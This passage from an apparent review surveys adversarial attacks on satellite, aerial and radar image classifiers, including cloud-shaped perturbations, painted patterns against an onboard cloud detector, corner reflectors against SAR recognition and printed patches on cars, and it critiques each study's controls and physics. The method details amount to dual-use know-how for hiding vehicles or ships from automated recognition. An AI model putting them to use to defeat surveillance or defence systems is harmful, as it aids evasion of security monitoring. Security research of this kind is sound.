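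At each of 30 steps, their program makes 25 batches of copies of the pictures under attack. It rotates, rescales or crops each copy and blends a random rectangle half and half with the same area of another picture. The blending leaves the rest of the copy unchanged, so the aircraft usually remains recognisable. The program averages the gradients over all the copies, which stops the perturbation from depending on quirks of one view or one network.

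Liu's team also replaced the usual loss, whose slope with respect to the correct class's raw score *z* is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the network gives that class. When the network is 99.9% sure of the right answer, the slope is only −0.001, which is a weak signal for the attack. The new loss is −*z*, whose slope is always −1. Another term discourages fine-grained noise, because networks respond to it differently.

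With ResNet-34 as the substitute, the aircraft examples fooled the other networks 90.4% of the time on average. The team attacked only pictures that every network had labelled correctly, so accuracy on them fell from 100% to 9.6%. The substitute and target networks again shared their training pictures.

Inception-ResNet-V2 was much harder to fool than the other networks. The attack succeeded on 47% of aircraft pictures without the term against fine noise, and on 75% with a heavy weight on that term. But raising the weight beyond half that level made the attack less effective against the other networks, so an attacker who does not know the target's design cannot tell which weight to use.

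### Weaknesses inherited from public models

Most developers start with a downloaded image network, and an attacker can download the same one. The network has already learned from ImageNet's everyday photographs. Developers keep most of its weights and retrain the last layers on overhead pictures.

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker could get by knowing only which public network a developer started from. The attacker had no satellite pictures, no list of classes and no access to the finished classifier.

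Without a class list, the attacker has no wrong label to aim for, so the attack picks a neuron, one of the intermediate numbers that the public network computes, and searches for a perturbation that drives it far above its normal range. In a trial on ResNet50, the classifier's accuracy was 86.5% when the target value was the neuron's average and 5.3% when it was ten standard deviations higher. Much larger targets worked less well. The stronger version of the attack drives 12 neurons at once, chosen because their values carry overlapping information.

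The search uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs to produce a single perturbation that the attacker can add to any picture. The perturbation changes no pixel value by more than 16/255. The team made ten perturbations for each network and added each one to every test picture.

| Network | UCM before | UCM, 1 neuron | UCM, 12 neurons | AID before | AID, 12 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.2% | 18.3% | 11.5% | 89.7% | 5.4% |
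| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 20.9% | 14.4% | 90.4% | 6.8% |
| VGG11 | 90.8% | 50.2% | 28.3% | 89.8% | 16.1% |
| VGG19 | 91.3% | 28.4% | 16.8% | 87.4% | 8.9% |

On average, the 12-neuron attack lowered the four networks' accuracy by about 75 percentage points on UCM and 80 on AID. The attack does less damage when the attacker guesses wrong about which public network a classifier is based on. On UCM, a perturbation made on ResNet18 lowered the accuracy of a classifier based on EfficientNet B0 from 90.3% to 41.4%, and that of one based on MobileNet V3 from 93.8% to 58.9%. A perturbation made on VGG11 lowered the MobileNet classifier's accuracy only to 72.8%.

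This is probably the most worrying laboratory result for a satellite operator, because the attacker needs so little. The main uncertainty is how much retraining would help. Bai and colleagues froze nearly all of the public weights, but a developer who retrains the whole network would move it further from the version the attacker holds.

The same question applies to newer general-purpose models. A remote-sensing foundation model is a large network trained on great quantities of satellite imagery so that others can adapt it to many tasks. A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture. If many operators build on one public foundation model, a perturbation made for that model might work against all of them, as it did for classifiers built on ResNet and VGG. But neither Bai's team nor the other researchers in this section attacked either kind of model. They tested older convolutional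 networks, from AlexNet of 2012 to designs of around 2020, so their scores do not predict how a much larger model would respond.

### Perturbations that look like weather

Attackers can keep a person from noticing an attack by using faint noise or by making a large change that looks ordinary. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) used cloud for the second approach in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*.

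They draw it with Perlin noise, a technique from computer graphics for natural textures. Normally its shapes are random, so the team trained a small network to turn a short list of numbers into a cloud. Changing the numbers changes the cloud's shape, position and thickness. The program then mixes the cloud into the picture:

x′ = x · (1 − M) + c · M.

M is the cloud's opacity at each pixel and c is the cloud's colour. Ma's team capped the opacity at 0.65, so some of the ground always shows through, but set no limit on how much a pixel value may change.

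The attacker has no access to the target network's internals but can submit images and read the probability of each class. The program starts with 100 random clouds, combines those that most reduce the probability of the correct class, and repeats the process. It stops when the label changes or after 3,000 queries.

The tests covered UCM and a larger collection, NWPU-RESISC45, from which the team removed the "cloud" class. Before the attack, the eight target networks had accuracies between 87% and 94%. The team attacked 400 pictures from UCM and 500 from NWPU-RESISC45. On average, the clouds caused the networks to mislabel 90.7% of the UCM pictures and 94.7% of the NWPU-RESISC45 pictures that they had labelled correctly before. For ResNet18 on UCM, this means accuracy fell from 90% to about 6%.

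On average, a successful attack took 207 queries on UCM and 149 on the other collection. At 100 clouds per round, that is one or two rounds, and the first round is random. The network may therefore have misclassified many pictures under ordinary-looking clouds that nobody had optimised. Ma and colleagues compared their method with seven other attacks but not with random clouds of the same thickness. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the attack exploits an adversarial weakness or the network copes badly with cloud in general, as a network trained on clear pictures might well do.

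Some of the errors were also mild. All the networks the team attacked mostly labeled clouded baseball diamonds as golf courses. More generally, VGG16 tended to label clouded images as road intersections, and DenseNet121 tended to label them as sparse housing. Maps of the pixels that most affected ResNet18's answer suggest one reason for the errors. In a picture of an airplane, adding the cloud moved the influential area from the aircraft to the ground around it.

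Clouds made for one network fooled another less often, between 25% and 56% of the time on UCM and between 34% and 83% on NWPU-RESISC45. An attacker who can't query the target would be limited to these lower rates. Ma and colleagues believe people are less likely to notice their clouds than the coloured blocks and lines of other query-based attacks, but they did not test this with viewers. An operator's software might also detect the cloud and discard the picture before it reached the classifier, in which case the attack would have hidden the scene without fooling the classifier.

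Attackers can also use simulated weather to attack detectors. Ma and colleagues describe two earlier attempts. Tang and co-workers imitated snow, fog, shadow and sun flare in aerial images, but the results contained unnatural rings and triangles. Sun and co-workers added clouds to images to attack networks that pick out the most conspicuous object in a scene. Their clouds covered the entire image, and the attack required the network's gradients.

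### When full access gives a weak result

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can normally expect to fool it. In Ma's comparison, repeated gradient steps with a budget of 0.05 fooled the eight classifiers on 99% of UCM images. A test on another set of overhead images had a very different result.

Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, trained a VGG-19 network to detect whether a picture contained a building. The pictures came from SpaceNet, a public collection, and each showed a 200-metre-wide square of Rio de Janeiro at 0.5 metres per pixel. The network correctly classified 92% of 1,389 test pictures. The team then used the network's weights to attack it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). The counts they report add up to only 30 pictures.

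| Attack and size | Buildings missed, of 20 | Empty scenes called "building", of 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 90% |
| PGD, 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 77% |
| PGD, 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 60% |
| PGD, 1 | 17 | 1 | 40% |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 77% |
| FGSM, 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 73% |
| FGSM, 1 | 0 | 8 | 73% |

The single-step method never hid more than one building, and mainly made the network detect buildings that were not there. Projected gradient descent hid most of the buildings, but only at the largest perturbation size. Lanier and colleagues do not give units for these sizes. If 1 stands for the full brightness range, even the smallest, 0.3, is more than four times the limit of 16/255 that Bai's team used.

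A third attack, DeepFool, keeps going until it finds a change that works. The team reported that it always succeeded, took 226 seconds on average, and left changes that were very hard to see. If small, effective perturbations existed for these pictures, the other two attacks probably failed because of how the team ran them, not because the network was unusually robust. The test also used 30 pictures, so each one shifts the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

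### What editing pixels assumes

Each of these experiments can show that a network has a weakness by finding a kind of change to a given picture that leads to a wrong answer. A few hundred pictures are enough to show this, and to show that 95% accuracy on unaltered pictures is not evidence of security. The success rates are harder to compare because the attackers started with different advantages and the teams calculated the rates from different sets of pictures.

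| Study | What the attacker has | Limit on the change | Pictures in the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czaja and colleagues | Weights, and one or four views of the place | Opaque square 30 to 50 m wide | Those labelled correctly beforehand |
| Xu and Ghamisi | Substitute trained on the target's own pictures | 1, no unit | All test pictures |
| Liu and colleagues | Substitute trained on the target's own pictures | 16 | Those that all six networks labelled correctly |
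| Bai and colleagues | The public network behind the target | 16/255 | All test pictures |
| Ma and colleagues | Class probabilities, up to 3,000 queries | Cloud opacity up to 0.65 | Those labelled correctly beforehand |
| Lanier and colleagues | Weights | 0.3 to 1, no unit | 30 pictures |

Xu and Ghamisi's attack success rate includes images that the network would have mislabelled without the attack. These add at most four percentage points for Inception-v3 on the UC Merced (UCM) dataset. They matter more in segmentation, where networks mislabel many pixels even without an attack.

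All six teams judged their attacks by accuracy or success rates and did not report how confident the networks were in their wrong answers. Chen's airplane example illustrates high confidence scores, but the studies don't show how common such scores are. An operator who sends only answers scoring below, say, 0.9 to an analyst would need this information, because wrong answers above that threshold would go unreviewed.

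All the researchers except Czaja's team also counted any wrong label as a success. Labelling a baseball diamond as a golf course therefore counted as much as labelling a harbour as a forest, although few attackers would have any use for the first error.

The images also differ from those that operational satellites deliver. UCM and Vaihingen consist of aerial images, while AID and the collections of ship and aircraft images come from Google Earth. Most are processed three-band colour images, already cropped around one scene. None of the six teams attacked the 13-band, 10-metre data that Sentinel-2 delivers.

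The most important assumption in these experiments is that the attacker can edit the stored image. Such an attacker has simpler options, such as copying a patch of open water over a ship, which should work on any detector and requires no knowledge of neural networks. An adversarial example is worth the extra effort only if a person may later look at the image and the attacker needs them to still see the ship.

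## Laboratory attacks on infrared, hyperspectral and radar data

Attackers keep their changes to colour pictures faint, or disguise them as weather, because a person might look at the result. They have less need to do so with other kinds of satellite data. A screen shows only three colours at a time, so an analyst who opens a 13-band Sentinel-2 image in natural colour sees the red, green and blue bands but none of the infrared ones. Radar pictures are hard for people to read even when all the data is on the screen. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that this difficulty makes users depend on software and gives an attacker less reason to be subtle.

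Physics also limits what these sensors can record from a real scene. A pixel's values in different bands must together match a real surface, and a radar pixel's brightness must match a real echo. These limits constrain an attacker who alters the scene, but not one who edits a stored file.

### A clear scene labelled cloudy

In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) attacked a copy of CloudScout, the network that detects clouds on board ESA's small satellite Φsat-1. CloudScout gives each scene a single label, and the satellite sends down only the scenes labelled "not cloudy", so a clear scene mislabelled "cloudy" may be lost.

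The team rebuilt the network from its published design and trained it on three of the 13 bands in Sentinel-2 images: blue, near infrared and "coastal aerosol", at the violet end of the spectrum. The network should label a scene cloudy only when cloud covers more than 70% of it. Before the attack, it classified 95% of test scenes correctly and labelled about 2.5% of the clear ones cloudy. Du and colleagues assume that the attacker has the network's weights, which they consider realistic because the designers published the model and its training data in detail.

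The attack places a flat square pattern of 100 by 100 pixels in a clear scene of 512 by 512. At 20 metres per pixel, the square is 2 kilometres wide and covers just under 4% of the scene. To find the pattern, a program minimises

Ψ + α · Φ + β · Ω.

Ψ falls as the network's "cloudy" score rises, and depends only on the three bands the network uses. Φ measures how far each pixel of the pattern is from the nearest real paint. Ω measures how much the pattern differs from a chosen hill or desert landscape in the red, green and blue bands. The weights α and β set how much importance the attacker gives to realistic materials and camouflage relative to the "cloudy" score. Blue affects both the cloud score and the camouflage term, so the camouflage term leaves only the other two cloud bands unconstrained.

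To restrict the pattern to real materials, the team measured 80 exterior paints with a spectrometer and worked out how each would appear in the 13 bands. Every pixel of the pattern then had to be a mixture of these paints. The term Φ also pulls each pixel towards a single paint. The team used the program to design the pattern on 2,000 clear scenes, with random changes of position, rotation and brightness, and tested it on 400 others.

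| Limits on the pattern | Clear test scenes labelled cloudy | Average "cloudy" score |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern in the scene | 0% | 0.05 |
| None | 97% | 0.95 |
| Paint mixtures | 88% | 0.83 |
| Close to single paints | 81% | 0.75 |
| Paint mixtures, hill camouflage | 86% | 0.80 |
| Paint mixtures, desert camouflage | 75% | 0.73 |
| Close to single paints, hill camouflage | 72% | 0.70 |
| Close to single paints, desert camouflage | 63% | 0.61 |

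Realistic paint and camouflage together reduced the number of successful attacks by up to a third. The average cloud score also fell, so a satellite that discarded only scenes with very high scores might keep more of the attacked scenes. The team judged the camouflage by eye and did not test it with viewers.

The square's resemblance to a cloud does not fully explain its effect, because a real cloud of the same size would cover less than 4% of the scene, far below the 70% at which the network should change its output. A plain white square would have tested this directly, but the main results do not include one.

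The attack was much weaker when the large square was split into four squares, each 1 kilometre wide, with the same total area. With colours close to single paints, the four squares made the network label 13% of clear scenes as cloudy when they were far apart and 38% when they were close together, compared with 81% for the single large square.

Du's team then tried three changes to the network and designed a new pattern against each. Doubling the network's size with wider layers lowered the attack's success rate from 81% to 62%. Doubling it with two extra layers lowered the rate only to 75%. Giving the network all 13 bands lowered the rate to 4%, but made cloud detection slightly worse and put a heavier load on the satellite's computer.

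The 13-band result seems to contradict the linear detector described earlier, in which extra bands made an attack easier, but the two attackers control different things. An intruder who edits the file can raise or lower each band separately, while paint that changes a pixel's near-infrared value also changes the other bands. Du and colleagues suggest that biasing all 13 bands at once is harder. They did not test the 13-band network against an edited file, so the result supports extra bands only as a protection against paint.

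The paint measurements make this one of the more realistic simulations, but two steps in its physics are questionable. The team multiplied each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight. The Sentinel-2 images already record reflectance, so this step probably gave the paints the wrong balance between bands. The method also assumes that a mixture of paints reflects the average of its ingredients, which is true of separate patches within a 20-metre pixel but not of paints stirred together.

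Nobody has photographed the pattern from orbit. Du and colleagues had no control over a satellite and could not afford to cover 4 square kilometres with the pattern, though they note that some airports and solar farms are larger. Φsat-1 also carries a different camera from Sentinel-2, so the success rates may not apply to the network that flew on Φsat-1.

### Hyperspectral classifiers

A hyperspectral sensor records brightness in many narrow wavelength bands, giving each pixel a detailed spectrum. Classifiers use this spectrum to identify the type of surface in each pixel. Xu and colleagues consider attacks more serious for hyperspectral images than for ordinary ones, because labelled training data is scarce and each pixel has many values to alter.

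In one example, PResNet, a hyperspectral classifier, made a map from an image altered with a perturbation budget of 0.04, and only 35.01% of the map's labels were right. The example does not include the accuracy on the unaltered image, so how much of the error the attack caused is unclear.

Neighbouring bands usually have similar values, since most surfaces reflect similar shares of light at nearby wavelengths. A perturbation need not preserve this similarity. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025), which covers four benchmark datasets, reports that adversarial examples are not smooth and that they distort or erase the spectral details that distinguish classes. An altered spectrum may therefore match no real surface, although a person viewing three of the bands as a colour picture would see nothing odd.

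Newer attacks still make faint changes to stored data. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) describes an attack on networks that the attacker cannot inspect. It works by disturbing both the intermediate values and the final scores of a substitute network. None of these hyperspectral attacks uses anything like Du's paint library, so they provide little evidence of what someone could achieve by altering the ground.

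### How radar forms a picture

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is imaging radar that builds a detailed picture from echoes collected along the satellite's path. It works at night and through cloud. The radar sends identical pulses as it moves. The echo from a point at distance *r* returns after 2*r*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, so the distance can be calculated from the delay.

As the radar passes, the distance *r* changes slightly from pulse to pulse. This shifts the echo's phase, its position within the cycle of the wave. Points at different places along the path produce different sequences of phase shifts, which a processor uses to tell the points apart. For most recognition networks, a last step keeps the signal strength at each pixel and drops the phase.

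*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares the usual perturbations with real echoes. A small metal object appears as a bright peak surrounded by fainter "side lobes", because the radar collects echoes over a limited stretch of its path and a limited range of frequencies. An attack that raises or lowers each pixel's value separately does not produce this pattern.

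In their radar model, a grid of 85 by 85 measurements produces a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. Each measurement has a strength and a phase, so 14,450 numbers determine 16,384 pixel values. Most combinations of pixel values therefore match no possible set of echoes.

### Pixel changes and added objects

The first experiments on SAR networks altered the finished image using attacks developed for ordinary photographs. Xu and colleagues reported that the networks' wrong answers clustered in a few classes, and that SAR adversarial examples fooled other networks more often than optical ones did.

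Researchers disagree about how small a change can fool a SAR network. Peng and colleagues report that earlier teams succeeded with extremely small perturbations. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) argues that SAR images contain so little information that effective attacks need stronger and more visible changes. Both claims could be true, since even a small change may stand out against a radar image's plain background. The *SRAW-Attack* method warps the image, which shifts a vehicle's brightest points relative to one another. Warping a finished image also bends the side lobes, so the result may still not match any real radar echo.

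Peng's team allows the attacker to add only scatterers, which are simplified objects such as a corner, a cylinder or an edge. Seven numbers describe each one: its strength, its two coordinates, its length and orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and with viewing angle. A program calculates the echo, forms an image from it and adds that image to the original one. With three scatterers, the attacker adjusts 21 numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

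The tests used MSTAR, a set of images of ten types of ground vehicle, with a resolution of about 0.3 metres, that a US military programme released in the 1990s. On 1,000 images that eight networks had all labelled correctly, one scatterer fooled the networks 53.7% of the time on average, two 77.1% and three 87.2%. One network labelled a rocket launcher a tank with 97.43% confidence. The attack was much weaker without access to the target network's weights. Three-scatterer examples made for the network VGG11 fooled the other seven 33.0% of the time.

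Scatterers also retained more of their effect than pixel perturbations did when the team added noise or filtered the image. Training a network on pixel attacks gave it almost no protection against scatterers, which suggests that the two exploit different weaknesses. A network's results against pixel attacks are therefore a poor guide to its performance against objects on the ground. Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore test their defence against both in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*.

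Peng's method is also physically flawed because it can place scatterers in a vehicle's radar shadow, the area behind the vehicle that the pulses hardly reach. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that an object there would reflect too little to appear in the image, and that the shadow moves when the radar looks from another direction. Their own attack allows scatterers only on the vehicle itself.

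In tests with 100 images and nine networks, Ye and colleagues report much higher success rates for their method than for Peng's. However, they first deleted every scatterer that Peng's method had placed off the vehicle, and Peng's team had not designed the method to keep scatterers on it. The comparison shows that Peng's attack depends on implausible positions, but it is not a fair test of the two search methods.

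Both teams also add the scatterer's brightness to that of the original picture. Peng and colleagues treat this as equivalent to adding the echoes, which would be correct if the picture still contained the phase. Two equally strong echoes in one pixel can double the signal or cancel out, depending on their phases, but adding two brightness values can never make a pixel darker. The error is probably largest on the vehicle, where the original echoes are strong, so Ye's more realistic positions may make this part of the simulation less accurate.

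### Reflectors that work from any direction

Peng's and Ye's teams choose scatterers for one image at a time, which assumes the attacker knows exactly where the radar will be. Lemeire and colleagues drop this assumption and simulate an attacker who places corner reflectors on and around a vehicle. Each of their reflectors has three 30-centimetre-wide plates at right angles, which send a radar pulse back towards its source.

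The program calculates 15 routes by which a pulse can bounce off one, two or three of the plates. It then simulates how the radar measures and focuses the echoes. For each type of vehicle, the attacker must find one arrangement of the plates that misleads the network from as many directions as possible. In the main tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the target network, AConvNet, which was designed for SAR pictures.

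| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the radar's direction | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 3 | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4 | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 8 | Nothing | 82.2% |
| 1 | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1 | Exactly | Up to 99.2% |

The random arrangements provide the control that Czaja's and Ma's experiments lacked. Like the optimised reflectors, they faced in four evenly spaced directions, but they rarely fooled the network, so extra bright spots alone do not explain the 69.1%. The 99.2% figure comes from testing each arrangement on the same picture used to design it. Only this test gives the attacker as much knowledge as the earlier studies did, and the drop to 47.3% when the direction is uncertain shows how much those studies assumed.

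An arrangement designed for AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, on 76.9% of pictures. Arrangements designed for the other networks generally transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool.

This is the most thorough radar simulation among these studies, but it leaves out pulses that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and cases where the vehicle blocks a reflector from view. The attacker also needs good estimates of the radar's specifications and must position each reflector precisely. MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale, so the team had to assume how bright a reflector would look. They set its peak at half the average brightness of the vehicles' strongest pixels. A fainter reflector would presumably lower the success rates.

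The vehicle images also weaken all three scatterer studies. The MSTAR radar took them from an aircraft about 5 kilometres away, not from a satellite. According to Lemeire and colleagues, all the images of each vehicle type show the same scene from different angles. *SRAW-Attack* cites evidence that SAR networks rely partly on the background. AConvNet's 99.6% accuracy before the attack may therefore come partly from the network recognising the ground around each vehicle, and a network trained on more varied scenes might react differently to added reflectors.

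### Darkening a ship

Corner reflectors can only add bright spots. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, instead make a ship darker. They subtract a patch from the picture:

x′ = x − δ · M.

Here δ is the patch, and M is 1 for pixels inside it and 0 elsewhere. They tie the patch's average strength to the brightness of the pixels beneath it, so that the altered area does not stand out.

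On 100 pictures, the patches made by Zhang and colleagues raised the share of ships that the detector YOLOv5-M missed from 4.0% to 41.3%. They also raised false detections from 0.04 to 1.02 per picture, a serious drawback for an attacker who wants to hide a ship without drawing attention. AdvPatch, an older method that replaces pixels, raised the share missed to only 30.4%. But Zhang and colleagues used the correct labels to place their patches on the ships and placed the AdvPatch ones at random, which may explain part of the difference.

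The team suggests that a jamming signal could produce the same darkening, but tested the attack only by changing pixels. With a real radar, the jamming signal would have to cancel the ship's echo, so its phase would have to stay opposite to the echo's while the radar passed. Lemeire and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks on SAR recognition and found none that anyone had demonstrated physically.

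## Field trials of printed patterns seen from above

Researchers have tested attacks on radar networks only on computers, but they have tested attacks on optical detectors with printed adversarial patches. Two teams placed the patches in real scenes and photographed them from above, and a third did so with model cars. Their results conflict. One team sharply lowered a detector's scores for three cars, while another found no video frame in which a patch worked. Much of the conflict probably comes from how the teams chose patch sizes.

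### Patches on and around cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked YOLOv3, a common detector that gives each box an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains an object. Some of the team also designed a painted square to fool a cloud detector, but in this study the researchers made their patterns and photographed them. They trained the detector to find cars using about 20,000 overhead pictures from a collection with 15-centimetre pixels. They then photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 metres.

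One printed pattern was a rectangle of 1.19 by 0.84 metres for the roof of a car. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around three sides of a car, so a driver could park inside them without altering the car.

A program with full access to the detector optimised each pattern on hundreds of pictures of the scene where the team would later use it. The program adjusted the pattern to lower the detector's highest objectness score in each picture, while randomly varying the pattern's size, rotation, brightness and contrast. Two other terms in the loss function kept the colours close to printable ones and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

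The team printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed a grey, a white and a blue car with and without them, collecting 7,351 frames. They also pasted the optimised patterns and random patterns of the same size into stored pictures.

| Scene and pattern | Drop in score on screen, random pattern | Drop on screen, optimised pattern | Drop in the field, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
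| Side street, strips | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, roof | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the side street, the printed roof patch worked about as well as the digital version. The strips were the best design in digital tests but the weaker of the two outdoors. The digital and field results are not exactly comparable, because the team could test the same image with and without the pattern digitally, but had to compare averages over different frames in the field.

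Du and colleagues used a detection threshold of 0.5 for their example images, in which cars without patches scored above 0.9. A 75% drop from 0.9 gives a score of about 0.23, so the detector would miss the car. After a 25% drop, the score would be about 0.67 and the detector would still report it. The team plots the detection rate over many thresholds instead of giving a single figure, so the table cannot show how many cars went undetected.

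The field trial also had no printed random pattern for comparison. This matters less on the side street, where the roof patches lowered the scores by far more than the 29% that a random pattern achieved on screen. For the car park, however, a random pattern halved the scores on screen, and the optimised patch did no better on two of the three real cars, so any large sheet of coloured paper might have had the same effect there.

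Newer digital tests make this gap look more serious. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the on-screen experiments with the same type of detector. Its mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds, was 56.2% on unaltered pictures, 20.0% with a random pattern on each roof and 6.0% with an optimised one. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, but random patterns alone caused most of it, about 36 of the 50 points lost with roof patterns and 29 of the 49 lost with strips.

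Woo and Lee suggest that the strips did worse outdoors because they depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors or a change of view can disturb, while a roof patch moves with the car. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their study does not add a second field trial. Its table of physical results cites Du's paper and contains the same scores, and the frame totals also match.

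### Trials that found no effect

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California. The drone took 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres) and all but one at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The team fixed printed patches, the main ones 1.2 metres square, to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route.

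The researchers used four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The others were trained further on satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, aerial images with 15-centimetre pixels, or pictures from a low-flying drone. The patches worked well on screen. The larger patch lowered the mean average precision of the drone-trained version from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71.

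In the field, the team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In their example frames, the satellite-trained detector still put a box around the Jeep, and the patch on its roof produced no false detections. The team judged the videos by eye and did not report detection rates with and without patches, but because they found no successes, those rates would probably have added little.

The researchers then checked their own work for mistakes. When they photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the detector reported objects that were not there, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. When they pasted a digital patch into the desert footage, the attack worked, so the desert was not the cause either. They suspect the patches were the wrong size.

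The sizes support this. In satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, a patch 160 pixels wide represents 48 metres of ground, but the team printed it 1.2 metres wide, 40 times smaller. In their on-screen example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. The team optimised only one of its eight patches with random changes of size, from half to double, and that patch did no better than the others. Du's team, by contrast, optimised each pattern at roughly the size it would have in the scene.

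The trial is therefore good evidence that a patch fails if its designer ignores its size on the ground, but weak evidence about patches of the right size. Unlike Du's, these patches were meant to create false detections on themselves and draw the detector away from other objects, so a working patch on the Jeep's roof would have replaced one detection with several. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that such attacks pose no immediate threat, but accept that other patches or better-trained detectors might give a different result.

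Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, took more care over size. They designed a decal 2 metres wide for simulated drone pictures and allowed for the loss of fine detail at height. For the physical test, they printed it at a reduced scale and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. A small car photographed from close by fills as many pixels as a real one seen from a drone. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each showing a model vehicle with and without the decal from the same position, and calculated that these matched heights of 12 to 49 metres.

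Of these pairs, 21 were at heights the simulation had covered. In all 21, the detector RetinaNet found the vehicle both with and without the decal. From the decal's 21 failures, the team calculates with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at most 13.3%, which does not rule out the simulation's 12.1%. This limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one attempt, the limit is about 35%.

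RetinaNet was also a poor choice for detecting an effect, because in the simulation the decal hid only 5.1% of the vehicles the network had found before the attack, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary decal of the same size. The decal worked much better on segmentation networks, but the one the team tried on the photographs recognised the unaltered models well enough in only 5 of 24 cases. Shrestha and colleagues say that nobody should cite their limit as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors. They also count Woo and Lee's study as independent support for their result, although its field figures come from the trial in which patches did lower the scores.

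| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Fixed at 40 m, drone at 60 m | Drone, mostly at 122 m | Close to models, matching 12 to 49 m |
| Resolution | Detector trained on 15 cm pixels | Mostly 1,920 by 1,080 video | Simulated pictures, typically 7.5 cm pixels |
| Scenes and vehicles | Two scenes, three cars | One property, one Jeep | Two model vehicles |
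| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
| Comparison in the field | Same cars without patches | Footage without patches | Same model without the decal |
| Result | Scores 25% to 80% lower | No frame with the intended effect | 0 of 21 vehicles hidden |

### What is lost between screen and camera

Patches lose some of their effectiveness before printing, because one pattern has to work for many views. Shrestha's team measured this loss on 24 simulated pictures with the segmentation network SegFormer-B0. Patches tailored to a single picture defeated the network every time, even in printable colours. One printable patch designed for all the training pictures defeated it in 41.7% of cases, and most of its effect was on the part of the vehicle it covered.

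The team printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that printing had made the colours 46% less vivid on average. To test how much this weakens an attack, they designed patches with the same settings but two palettes, one of evenly spaced screen colours and one of colours their printer could produce. They repeated each design three times.

Printable colours raised the attack's average success rate against SegFormer-B0 from 10.6% to 14.7%, but lowered it against the detector YOLOv8n from 6.2% to 4.4%. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and the same intended lightness and vividness gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%, so the particular hues seem to matter. However, the simulation showed each patch in the colours of its own palette, so the comparison does not measure how much less effective a patch becomes when a printer alters its intended colours.

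Outdoors, sun and shade change the colours again. During the desert trial, bright sun caused glare on the Jeep, and dust and trees sometimes hid part of it. But on the side street, Du's team found almost no difference between sun and shade for the grey car, and a somewhat stronger effect in shade for the white one. Their car-park results do not isolate the effect of light, because the blue car stood in shade and the other two in sun. In Shrestha's simulation, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 ranged only from 10.8% in the evening to 17.4% in the morning.

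The camera's angle matters more. From 60 degrees off the vertical, a flat patch appears half as long in one direction, so the pattern covers fewer pixels. In simulation, the success rate was 28.9% within 10 degrees of the vertical, 7.4% between 30 and 40 degrees, and zero beyond 60 degrees.

Height has a similar effect, because each pixel covers more ground and averages away fine detail. In nearly vertical views, the simulated decal's success rate fell steeply as the camera rose:

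| Simulated camera height | Success against SegFormer-B0 |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 3.6% |

An ordinary decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the loss is due to the optimised pattern. Each row is based on 55 to 68 views of only three vehicles, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The field trials provide little evidence about the effect of the atmosphere, since even the desert drone took its pictures through only about 120 metres of air. Du and colleagues instead added artificial snow, rain, fog and brightness changes to their stored pictures. This reduced the roof patch's effect on the scores from 71% to 62% on the side street and from 88% to 77% in the car park. When they included these effects in the design process, the patches became weaker.

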